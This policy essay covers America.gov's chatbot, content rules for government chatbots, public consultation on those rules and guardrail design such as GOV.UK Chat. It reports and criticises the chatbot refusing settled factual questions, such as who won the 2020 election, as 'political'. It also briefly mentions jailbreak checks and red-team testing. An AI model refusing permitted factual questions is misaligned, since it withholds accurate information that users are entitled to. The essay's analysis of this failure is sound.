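America.gov opened on 29 September 2026, and at first its answers contradicted the president who launched it. It said that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and cited the National Archives, which record 306 electoral votes for Biden and 232 for Trump, according to TheWrap's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*. It also told the Associated Press that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the result, that recent warming comes largely from human emissions, and that the Constitution forbids electing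 anyone president more than twice.

Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the refusals began the same day, while Trump was still speaking. When asked again about the election, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

At about 9:15 on Wednesday morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election, and it replied that it does not provide "political commentary, including election results". It also refused to answer her questions about the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. It refused an editor in New Jersey too, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was giving her factual answers again.

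The chatbot kept contradicting the president on some points. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on Wednesday the chatbot refused to answer an election question from the news agency AFP but rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing the official price index. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information".

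### Chance or steering

According to the headline on Weissert's article, the White House was responsible for the refusals, but the reporting shows only that the answers changed. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, in which case it would answer or refuse by chance. Gemini and Grok may treat such questions differently. The site also stores some answers and reuses them for up to two hours.

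The stored answers can explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, but not why refusals started, since a model must produce a refusal before the site can store it. A refusal from Tuesday's launch event would have expired long before Wednesday morning. The use of two models could explain the split between New Jersey and Arkansas, but it could explain a change over time only if the site also started sending more of these questions to the model that refuses them.

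Chance alone does not explain the order of events well. If the odds of a refusal had been constant, answers and refusals should have been mixed from the start. But reporters asked different questions in different words and published the striking replies, so their accounts are not a fair sample. In Florida, one of Lotz's colleagues got different responses when he asked who won than when he asked what federal sources say about who won.

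The suspicion of steering rests on the timing and the subjects refused, which included an election Trump lost, his impeachments and his convictions. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, told Lotz that it could be a matter of probability, but that the guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The inflation answer counts somewhat against this, because someone protecting the president would presumably have blocked it too. An official might also have restricted political questions to keep a services website out of party politics.

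Outsiders could have learned more by repeating one question. If the chatbot refused at random half the time, ten fresh attempts would all get answers only about one time in a thousand. Ten answers at noon followed by ten refusals at six would therefore practically rule out a fixed refusal rate. Finding out why the rate had changed would require the operator's records, because a new system prompt, an update by Google or xAI, and a shift of traffic between the models can all look the same from outside. GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot would not share its instructions.

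Asking who won in 2016 or 2024 as well as in 2020 would at least have tested whether the rule was neutral. On launch day the chatbot stated that Trump had won in 2016 and 2024. If it still did so while declining to name the 2020 winner, the rule could not have been a general ban on stating election results.

### Three rules for contested questions

An agency can tell its chatbot to refuse contested questions, state the official record, or present several views. The invented answers in the table show what each rule might produce when a user asks about a settled fact that politicians dispute or a name that the government has changed.

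| Rule | "Who won the 2020 election?" | "What is the department at the Pentagon called?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I don't answer political questions." | "I don't answer political questions." |
| State the official record | "Joe Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232, according to the National Archives." | "The Department of Defense" or "the Department of War", depending on which official page the search finds |
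| Present several views | "Officials certified Joe Biden as the winner. Donald Trump says the election was stolen." | "Some call it the Department of Defense and others the Department of War." |

Refusal is the easiest rule to apply, and it suits a question such as "Which party should I vote for?" Refusing to state a settled fact does harm, because it treats something recorded in the National Archives as a matter of opinion. It also lets politicians remove a fact from a government chatbot just by disputing it. Another problem is that "political" has no clear definition. An immigrant preparing for the American citizenship test has to know who the president is, and a chatbot that avoids politics too strictly could not help her study for that question.

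Presenting several views works better for questions about values, such as whether the state should pay for childcare, than for questions of fact. Doing so for the 2020 election result misleads users, because it treats a certified result and a false claim as rival opinions. It would also be hard to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle. Even on questions of value, the government has to choose which views to include, and its summary of its opponents' case will seldom satisfy them. Politely declining such questions seems better for a chatbot meant to help with forms and benefits.

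For questions about the election, the best rule is to rely on the official record, which gives a short answer that anyone can check. The rule only partly covers questions about inflation. The price index can show whether inflation was the worst on record but not whose fault it was, so a careful answer doesn't assign blame.

The rule's weakness is that it lets whoever controls the record determine the answer. In 2025 Trump signed an order to rebrand the Department of Defense as the Department of War. The chatbot used the old name on launch day, but a footnote in M-26-04 uses the new one, so official documents are inconsistent. The chatbot can handle this by ranking its sources. The statute still uses the old name, and the order allows the new one as a secondary title, so a good answer gives both names and explains the legal standing of each.

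Rules for climate change questions are harder to set because the answers can't be found in a statute. The chatbot based its launch-day answer on federal climate-science pages. Suppose an official who agrees with Trump that climate change is a hoax rewrote those pages next year. The chatbot would then give the opposite answer just as confidently, even if its instructions hadn't changed, and checking the answer against its source would not reveal the error. Refusing to answer would avoid the false statement but leave the user unaware that the pages had changed. Presenting several views might help if the chatbot could show the old text beside the new.

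No content rule fully solves this, but an agency can reduce the harm. It can have the chatbot name the page it used and the date the page last changed, as in "according to the agency's page, revised in March." The rules can specify in advance which bodies' findings the chatbot relies on for a subject, such as a statistics office for inflation or a national academy for climate science. Staff can keep old versions of pages and review any large change to a page on a contested subject before the chatbot uses it.

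The agency probably needs three rules and a fixed order for choosing between them. If a competent body has established a fact, the chatbot states it and names the body. If official sources conflict, the chatbot presents each one with its date and legal force. If the question is about what the government ought to do, the chatbot declines to answer and offers help with the services involved. Public consultation can help show how far people accept these limits.

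### Rules for offensive content

The agency should define offensive content mainly by what the chatbot may not do, such as demean people for their religion or mock someone in distress. Lists of forbidden words should play only a supporting role, because the same words can be an insult in one conversation and evidence in another. For example, a woman asking how to report a neighbour might type out the slur he shouted at her. If the chatbot blocked every message containing that word, it would turn her away. A rule against abuse would let it help her while still preventing it from using the slur about anyone.

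The rules should also cover how the chatbot responds to requests for abusive content. If a user asks for a joke mocking people on benefits, the chatbot can decline in one sentence and return to the service the user came for. A lecture on prejudice would probably annoy the user without helping anyone, and officials might class it as unsolicited ideological content.

Each rule needs at least one example of a question that the chatbot must answer and one that it must refuse, and ideally the two should be similar. The woman's report and the man's joke would make such a pair for a rule on insults. Examples help staff apply a rule more consistently, and testers can later turn them into test questions. Each rule also needs a named owner, so that there is a record of who made decisions such as counting election results as commentary.

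### Publishing the rules and their changes

A public rulebook would have let people compare America.gov's refusals with its stated policy. If the rules had required the chatbot to state certified election results, the refusals would have been a fault, whatever caused them. If the rules had required it to decline, the people who wrote them would have had to defend that choice.

A change log would have narrowed the possible causes. A useful log gives the time of each change, the old and new wording, the reason and who approved it. It also records changes of model, new versions from the supplier and changes in how the site divides questions between models. An entry during Trump's speech that moved election results to the list of refused subjects would have shown that the change was deliberate. If a complete log had no such entry, chance or the use of two models would have been a more likely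 explanation. The log would not prove anyone's motive, and an operator could leave an entry out, so outsiders would still want to repeat their questions and compare the results with the log.

Grok shows the value and the limits of publishing system prompts. xAI was already publishing Grok's system prompt before July 2025, so outsiders could see that the company had recently added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims and removed the line after the antisemitic posts. But the instructions that xAI later blamed came from another part of its software. A log that covers only the main system prompt can therefore mislead people about the cause.

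GSA's new clause will produce some of the necessary records. When a model works through intermediate steps such as retrieval, the supplier must make a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail available to the government, according to MeriTalk. The clause does not require anyone to publish these records.

The usual objection to publishing the rules is that it helps people get around them. That is a good reason to keep the details of filters for abuse or dangerous instructions private, but it hardly applies to a rule about elections, since a user who tricks a chatbot into naming the winner of the 2020 election does no damage. Publishing the rules would also fit the executive order, which allows partisan judgements in a model's output only if the user asks for them or can readily see them.

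## Using public input to write and revise the rules

The refusals on America.gov raise the question of who should decide what counts as political. Officials who write the rules alone may misjudge what users want, and users may suspect that a rule exists to protect the government. A public body can instead ask people what they expect of its chatbot. It frames a question, recruits participants, collects their statements or ratings, and looks for agreement. It then drafts rules, tests whether they change the chatbot's behaviour, publishes and explains its decisions, and repeats the process when something important changes.

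### The question and the people

Questions to the public should concern choices that officials are willing to change. Suppose a benefits office wants to know when its chatbot should offer to transfer users to a member of staff. It could show people example conversations and ask at what point they would have wanted a person. It would learn nothing by asking whether the chatbot should be helpful, since nearly everyone would say yes. Participants should also know the drawbacks of each option, since a chatbot that offers a person in every reply may lengthen the queue for everyone.

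Scenarios can bring out worries that people would not mention if asked directly. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* describes a scenario in which the services people received varied with their access to digital infrastructure. Officials used it to start a discussion about disadvantage.

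A representative sample of the population may contain very few people who need the service. If one adult in fifty has claimed a benefit in the past year, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 claimants. The office should therefore recruit extra claimants, carers and people with limited English, and report their answers separately. It also needs to let people take part by phone or on paper, because an online consultation leaves out the people who find chatbots hardest to use.

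### Surveys, online votes and panels

A survey is the quickest way to learn how common an attitude is. *People still want a human touch amid public sector's AI push* (Horton, 2026) reports that 52% of British adults would prefer more human interaction from central government, and 39% from local councils. The survey came from a trade association for contact centres and Route 101, a supplier with a share in a new contract to bring AI self-service to the British tax authority. Their involvement is a reason for caution, although the result does little to promote self-service. The bigger problem is that the benefits office can't use the result to decide whether to show a phone number at the start of a conversation or only after a failed answer.

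A month later, Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026) drew a more favorable conclusion in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, using a global survey by Boston Consulting Group, which advises governments. The two findings need not conflict, since someone may be glad to ask a chatbot about opening hours and still want a person to handle an appeal.

Online voting lets participants raise points that officials did not think of. On Polis, an open-source platform, people write short statements and vote on one another's. The voting costs little to run and can include thousands of people, but participants don't have to explain their votes or listen to anyone who disagrees. According to Participedia's *Polis* (2023), the platform's makers released its code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government.

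California's government has its own online programme, Engaged California. In its pilot, more than 900 people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires posted over 1,300 comments, weighed 19 policy options and sent an action plan to state and local governments. The programme's director co-wrote an opinion piece in the Miami Herald that credits the plan with influencing decisions on burying power lines and speeding up building permits. The director is not a neutral judge, and governments might have done some of this anyway. In May 2026 the state opened the programme to all Californians to discuss AI's effects on work and the economy, according to the California Legislature's analysis of a bill to make the programme permanent.

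Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sees an unresolved tension in such programmes. AI helps officials digest huge numbers of comments, but it can also "obscure what is authentically human". A consultation about a chatbot would be much less useful if chatbots wrote the comments, so the benefits office should check that participants are real people. Its staff should also read a sample of the original comments behind any AI-written summary.

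A deliberative panel is smaller and slower, but its members hear evidence and argue with each other. ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* sets out plans for a panel of about 100 Cambridgeshire residents, run by a University of Cambridge programme from November 2025 to March 2026. The topics included councils' contact centres. Participants first helped set the criteria for choosing research projects, then returned to question the researchers on the six funded projects.

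The residents were comfortable with AI doing repetitive office work, such as digitising hand-drawn planning maps (ai@cam, 2026). They were more cautious about systems that affected vulnerable people or consequential decisions, and they often asked whether something simpler would do the job. Their caution is a reason for the benefits office to offer a human adviser early when a user seems vulnerable, though the office would still need a way to recognise such users. A percentage from such a panel wouldn't mean much, because even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

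An office could sensibly have a panel work out the options and the arguments for them, then survey a larger sample about those options. If it can afford only one method, it should probably choose the panel, because rule-writers need to know why people want a person involved, and surveys seldom show that.

### Measuring agreement across groups

A simple count of votes can hide a minority that a rule would hurt. Polis therefore sorts participants into opinion groups, meaning people who tend to vote alike, and scores each statement by how well it does in every group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, add 1 to the number of agreeing votes and 2 to the number of all votes, and divide the first by the second. Then multiply the results:

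score = (agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2), multiplied over all groups

The added numbers give a group that has not voted a neutral value of one half. They also stop one or two early votes from producing an extreme result.

Suppose 100 people vote on two possible rules for the benefits chatbot. The software sorts them into a group of 80 who mostly like to solve problems online and a group of 20 who mostly prefer to talk to someone.

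| Rule | Agree, of 80 | Agree, of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a person only after three failed answers | 78 | 4 | 82% | 79/82 × 5/22 = 0.22 |
| Always show how to reach a person | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |

On a simple count the first rule wins. The score puts the second well ahead, because most of the smaller group rejected the first.

The number of groups also affects the score. A rule with 75% support in every group scores about 0.56 if there are two groups and 0.32 if there are four, so the office can't reuse one consultation's pass mark in another. The Computational Democracy Project also warns that the score can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups. The office should publish its grouping method and check whether another reasonable method would change which rules pass.

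A more serious weakness is that people who vote alike may not have the same needs. Ten of the 100 participants might be disabled, eight in the larger group and two in the smaller. If all ten reject a rule that everyone else supports, the rule still gets 72 of 80 votes in the larger group and 18 of 20 in the smaller, and scores 0.77. The measure protects a minority only if its members form their own voting group, so the office should also count votes separately for disabled people and for others whom a rule might affect differently. This means asking participants for sensitive information, which they should be free to withhold.

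### Principles from a thousand Americans

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used public input to write principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the model as the first, to their knowledge, to be tuned on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed statements that were repetitive, hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275. The software found two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other.

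The researchers then took the statements with the highest agreement scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. They chose that number so that training would work as before and the two lists would be comparable. The resulting pass mark was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in each group. The rule that the benefits chatbot should always show how to reach a person would have failed at 0.54, while the rule that every disabled participant rejected would have passed. A public body that copies the pass mark would be using a number set for technical convenience rather than by considering how much agreement a rule needs.

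Next, the researchers reworded each of the public's statements as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares pairs of answers against such instructions, and developers train the chatbot on the model's choices. The researchers trained one chatbot on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

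The public's list and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people. The two models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They seem to have judged Anthropic's model slightly less harmful, though the paper's labels for this result are inconsistent. The gap was 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

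When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model was more likely to decline to give an opinion on political survey questions. Together, these behaviors are close to the policy of stating established facts and staying out of disputes about values, which suggests that ordinary people can arrive at that policy unprompted. But the evidence is a small set of examples, and the researchers wrote some of the prompts to bring out differences between the models.

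These models are now far out of date, and newer models would not fill the study's gaps. The researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that how closely such a model follows any specific principle had "yet to be investigated". The researchers also left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in a trial run. A government can't do the same, since those people may have to use its chatbot. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching beforehand in communities with little experience of AI.

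### Rating answers instead of principles

Two people can agree that a chatbot should be "respectful" and still disagree about what it should write to a claimant who has missed a deadline. One might want it to tell her plainly, while the other might want it to ask first whether she is all right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that high-level principles may not settle such cases, and they did not try to rank principles that conflict.

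OpenAI avoided part of this problem by asking people about particular answers. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between five and twenty prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choice. All of them had to read English, so the group was less varied than the number of countries suggests.

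OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the rules, and OpenAI concedes that another model might interpret them differently.

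OpenAI tried two methods of turning the rankings into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes, and in the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed them. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Automated drafting can handle far more responses, but a person should read the conversations where a missed meaning could lead to a death.

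*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with criteria that the same participants had rated or written for each prompt. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, some of which contradicted each other. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include Islamic context. The researchers therefore also made a short version with up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. They admit that, because the conflicts were removed, this version often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant views.

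In a test of the criteria, 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, judged new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores did better at predicting the group's combined ranking, matching it on about three-quarters of pairs. A list of criteria can therefore predict a group's preferences fairly well, but it predicts any one user's preferences poorly.

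The criteria also show what is missing from an answer. In one test, a user wanted to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged papers and bribes. The everyday version of GPT-5 refused but did not clearly explain the legal penalties or suggest a lawyer who knows Guatemalan adoption law. The slower "thinking" version did both. Public input can shape how a chatbot refuses even when nobody doubts that it should.

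None of these experiments involved a government chatbot. Participants judged answers about universal basic income and family beliefs rather than practical matters such as a late benefit claim. A public body can therefore use the same methods but needs its own questions.

### From preferences to a tested rule

Few public bodies can retrain a model, so their rules usually go into the system prompt, the guardrails and the instructions for staff. All of these need more precise wording than a participant's statement provides. If the benefits panel says that people want a person "when it's serious", the office might draft: "When a user mentions an appeal, a stopped payment or eviction, show the helpline number and its opening hours first." It should then ask the panel whether that is what they meant. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and lists this as a limitation of the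 exercise.

The office can test the draft in the same way that the two 2023 models were compared. It changes only the rule and keeps the model, the official pages and the questions the same. It asks each question several times because answers vary between attempts. Suppose the new version offers to connect users with a person in 170 of 200 conversations about serious problems, up from 80 with the old version, but such offers also rise from 10 to 60 in 200 routine conversations. The rule is then sending people to the helpline who could have found their answer online, and the office should narrow it.

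Participants can then compare pairs of answers without knowing which version produced each one. A rule may work as the office intended and still annoy people, for example if every reply about a stopped payment opens with the same phone number.

### What a vote cannot settle

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The agreement measure partly answers this objection, since it can stop a large group from outvoting a small one. But it can't protect a right that most people in every group would give up. If 95% of each group wanted the chatbot to answer only in English, the rule would score about 0.9, but it would still be unlawful wherever the law requires services in other languages.

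The measure can also work against a minority. If all 80 people in the larger group voted for a rule that the chatbot treat asylum seekers politely and all 20 in the smaller group voted against it, the rule would score only 0.04, but the office should still keep it. The office therefore has to decide before voting starts which rights and facts are not open to a vote, and it should tell participants what they are.

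| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| How much may a claimant earn? | The law |
| Who won the last election? | The certified result |
| May the chatbot treat users worse because of their religion? | Equality law |
| Should its tone be formal or friendly? | Public input |
| When should it offer a person? | Public input, above any legal minimum and within the budget |
| Should it decline jokes about politicians? | Public input, with the same rule for every party |

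American federal agencies must also keep their rules consistent with the two principles of memorandum M-26-04. Public input can still help them do this, for instance by showing which answers people of different parties consider one-sided.

An operator may have good reasons to reject a popular proposal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand account, reports that many of OpenAI's participants wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular people. The company refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. The refusal seems right, because participants had judged single answers and nobody had asked them about the effects of a campaign generating a million.

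The same freedom would let a government consult the public and then ignore whatever it dislikes. It can make this harder by committing beforehand to answer every proposal that reaches a stated level of support. In each answer, the government should state whether it accepts the proposal, give the reason and name the official who decided. Others can check a reason such as "the law forbids it" or "it would require 40 extra staff", but not "after careful consideration". The Cambridgeshire residents were able to question the people who ran the projects, and a panel that meets again after the decision could question officials in the same way. Ministers could still reject any proposal, but the public would be able to see that they had done so.

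### When to revise the rules

*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing single elements. A public body could organise its rules the same way, so that it could add a rule on appeals without reopening the whole rulebook. The triggers below are proposals, and their time limits are matters of judgement.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
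| A law or an official figure changes | Correct the rule the same day, without a consultation |
| The chatbot causes serious harm | Restrict it at once and ask the panel to review the rule within a month |
| User complaints keep pointing to the same rule | Show the panel the conversations and ask for a better rule |
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat the tests, and revise the wording if behaviour has changed |
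| The chatbot starts to submit forms or make payments | Consult before launch, since people agreed only to a chatbot that answers questions |
| Support for a rule falls clearly in any group | Put the rule back to the panel |
| Nothing has happened for two years | Repeat the survey and review every rule |

Many apparent shifts in public opinion are due to chance. If 52% of a random sample of 1,000 people want a rule one year and 49% of a new sample want it the next, the office can't tell whether opinion has changed, because two samples of that size can easily differ by four points. For subgroups of 100 people, the difference can easily be about 14 points. The office should repeat the survey with the same wording before acting on a surprising result.

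A change of government is deliberately left out of the table. New ministers are entitled to propose different rules on matters that the law leaves open, but they should have to go through the same steps and publish their reasons. Urgent changes also need an expiry date. If a restriction lapses after 30 days unless a named official publicly renews it, an emergency refusal can't become permanent policy just because nobody remembered to lift it.

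## Building the content guardrails

Once an agency has its content rules, it needs software that applies them to every question and answer. A guardrail is a check outside the model that blocks, changes or reroutes a question or an answer. GOV.UK Chat is a useful example because GDS has published much of its design, although parts may have changed since. The table lists the layers in the order they run, starting with one that runs before anyone asks a question.

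| Layer | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Page selection | More than 700,000 GOV.UK pages | About 100,000 pages, split into passages |
| Question checks | The user's message | The same message, or a rejection |
| Router | A message that passed | A type of response, such as a greeting or a search for guidance |
| Retrieval | The question | The passages that match it best, in order |
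| Instructions | The question, the passages and the system prompt | A draft answer with its sources |
| Answer check | The draft | The same draft, or a list of the rules it broke |
| Fallback | A question the chatbot can't fully answer | A clarifying question, a partial answer, a refusal or a referral |

### Selecting the pages

The chatbot can search only about one in seven of GOV.UK's pages. Software removes whole documents of the types most likely to contain personal data, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the tool's official record from DSIT (the British science and technology department, which includes GDS). By June 2026 the number of pages was nearer 80,000, according to ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026). Removing documents is an easy way to protect someone like the nursery manager, since the search can't retrieve an accusation from a document that isn't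 in the index.

Filtering by document type misses a name in the middle of an ordinary guidance page and may remove pages that would have answered a question. The index updates whenever a department publishes or changes a page, so a new earnings limit should reach the chatbot quickly if the department corrects the page.

### Checks on the question

GOV.UK Chat searches each message for patterns that look like a phone number, an email address or a card number. If it finds one, it rejects the message and tells the user. The check keeps obvious personal details out of the stored records, but it can't recognise a name or a medical history in ordinary words. It will also reject some sensible questions. For example, someone who gets an email about a tax refund might ask whether the sender's address is genuine, and the check would reject the question because it contains the address. Engadget reports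 that America.gov claims to help stop people sharing personal information before they press send. Checking at that point is better for privacy if the check runs on the user's own device.

Another check looks for attempts to make the chatbot break its rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a Government Digital Service page for developers, describes this check as a separate request to a language model, which returns "pass" or "fail".

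An operator can also use a safety classifier, a model that sorts harmful questions from harmless ones. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI tested its own classifier on seven public collections of questions. The smaller version missed 9.5% of the harmful questions and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall as in the CitizenQuery test, was 90.9 out of 100. It scored 100 on a set of plainly harmful requests but only 83.5 on conversational messages, which are probably closer to what people type into a government chatbot. The developers argue that most of the apparent misses are errors in the test labels, but someone without a stake in the product should check this.

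The classifier's training data included a generated harmless counterpart for each kind of harmful question, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intention. An agency can test a filter with the paired examples from its content rules. If the filter blocks both examples in a pair, it is responding to wording rather than intent.

Long messages raise the risk of a false alarm, and people paste whole decision letters into chatbots. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes splitting long text into overlapping pieces and flagging all of it if any piece looks harmful. If each harmless piece had a 4.3% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless letter split into four pieces would set off the filter about 16% of the time.

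### Languages other than English

Safety filters do worse in many languages than they do in English, so testing only in English can miss the problem. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages, found that every family of safety models it tested did best in English. One had an F1 score of 98.56 in English, but the paper calls such scores a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with little training data.

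*HaloGuard 1.0* describes two failures that any operator should test for. When the training data contained too little harmless text in other scripts, the classifier was almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. The developers also used a language model to check whether translations of harmful requests into Amharic had kept their meaning, and it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. A public body that relies on a language model to check its Amharic answers could have the same problem.

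Singapore's new chatbot takes questions in all four official languages, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, so its operators need separate guardrail test results for each language. A British public body would want results for Welsh, which is not among the 46 languages that *HaloGuard 1.0* covers.

### Routing the question

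GDS explains that GOV.UK Chat's router is a language model that picks a response from a fixed set. "Hi, how are you?" gets a greeting, while a request for personal advice gets a suggestion of what the user can do instead. If official guidance can answer a question, the router sends it on to retrieval.

An agency can also use the router to apply the four treatments to different types of question, for example by sending questions about visa deadlines to staff. A routing mistake can then do as much harm as a missed block. If the router labels "My visa runs out on Friday, what now?" as a general question about visas, the chatbot will answer a question the agency wanted a person to handle. The agency should count routing errors separately for each type of question, because a high overall score can hide poor results on rare but dangerous types.

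### Recognising a user in danger

A user who writes that he has lost his benefit and cannot go on needs a different guardrail from a filter for harmful content. Such a filter might block his message, since text about self-harm can either encourage it or ask for help. A check for danger should instead offer him help immediately.

The chatbot should check for signs that a user is in danger before it does anything else, including searching for personal details. Otherwise, if a user in danger gives a phone number so that somebody can call, the chatbot may reply only that the user must remove it. The check should also cover the user's earlier messages, because "What's the point?" means something different after three questions about a stopped payment. When the check finds signs of danger, the chatbot should show text that staff have written and crisis workers have approved, with the emergency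 number first, then a crisis line and a way to reach a person. It should still help with the benefit afterwards, because losing it may be why the user is desperate.

A sensitive setting makes sense here because a false alarm does little harm. In the invented service described earlier, 100 of the 100,000 questions a month come from people in danger. A check that recognises 99% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would show a crisis number to 99 people in danger and 4,995 others, most of whom would ignore it. Passing all these conversations to staff could overwhelm them and delay help for the 99. The chatbot should therefore show the crisis number to everyone it flags and let each person choose whether to talk to someone.

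America.gov handled two explicit emergencies well, though these are easier to recognise than a hint of despair. In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder describes typing that she had chest pain and a numb left arm. The reply began "Call 9-1-1 now." When she asked about a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills, the chatbot put the Poison Control number first.

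The US Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, warns people not to use its new chatbot in an emergency. FedScoop's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* also reports that the chatbot cannot connect anyone to a person, although the department plans to offer live agents later in 2026. Until then, the chatbot especially needs the danger check, because some veterans will write to it in an emergency despite the warning.

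### Finding the passages and instructing the model

GOV.UK Chat searches for passages by meaning, then reorders them to favour current and relevant guidance, using weights for each document type that GDS worked out with its content specialists. The reordering helps when an old page and a new one use similar words.

But the newest page does not always give the policy in force. In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccination for every newborn. A federal judge paused that change in March, which restored the old recommendation while the government appealed. Gounder asked America.gov about the vaccination in three ways, and each time it relied on the December fact sheets and never mentioned the court order. When she asked how it chose between pages, its reply ranked the agency running the programme first and the most recent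 official source second. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the three answers.

The same chatbot made the opposite mistake on insulin. It said a $35 monthly cap applied only to participating Medicare drug plans. That was true of a pilot that began in 2021, but a 2022 law extended the cap to all Medicare drug plans. Sorting by date alone can't prevent both errors. Each page in the index needs a label for its legal status, such as "in force", "suspended" or "replaced", and a named lawyer or policy official who keeps the label correct.

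The system then sends the selected passages to the model in labelled fields, each with its page description and headings. In the childcare case, the headings matter because they show the model that a passage covers only minimum earnings. The model must also return its answer and the sources it used in a fixed format. GDS credits this with reducing invented links, and an operator can use software to check that every link was among those supplied. This check doesn't establish that the linked page supports the sentence beside it.

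Instructions also have limits. According to Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), the team added a check on finished answers because people who deliberately tried to make the chatbot fail had exposed problems that the team didn't believe it could fix by rewording the prompt.

### Testing each sentence against its source

GDS gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the answer check looks for. An agency can also check groundedness, because models add unsupported claims even when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a Vectara test in which models summarise documents. In results from October 2026, the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate, 5.6%, so an operator can't count on the next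 model to solve the problem.

To check an answer, software splits it into sentences, splits each sentence into single claims, and replaces words such as "she" with the person they refer to. It pairs each claim with the retrieved passages and uses a checking model to determine whether the passages support the claim. A sentence passes only if all its claims do. Otherwise the software can delete the sentence, ask for a new draft or use the fallback.

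Suppose a draft answer reads, "You can get 30 hours if you expect to earn at least £2,643.68 in the next three months, and there is no upper limit on income." The passage on minimum earnings supports the first half. The second half should fail the check unless a passage states that there is no upper limit, because not finding a limit doesn't prove that none exists. A check like this might have caught GOV.UK Chat's false statement to Dan Neidle that tax-free childcare has no upper income limit.

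The check does not detect omissions, so deleting the false half of that sentence would still leave a parent unaware of the income limit.

Researchers compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, 11 sets of claims that people have marked as supported or unsupported by a document. They use balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines in a formula equivalent to:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

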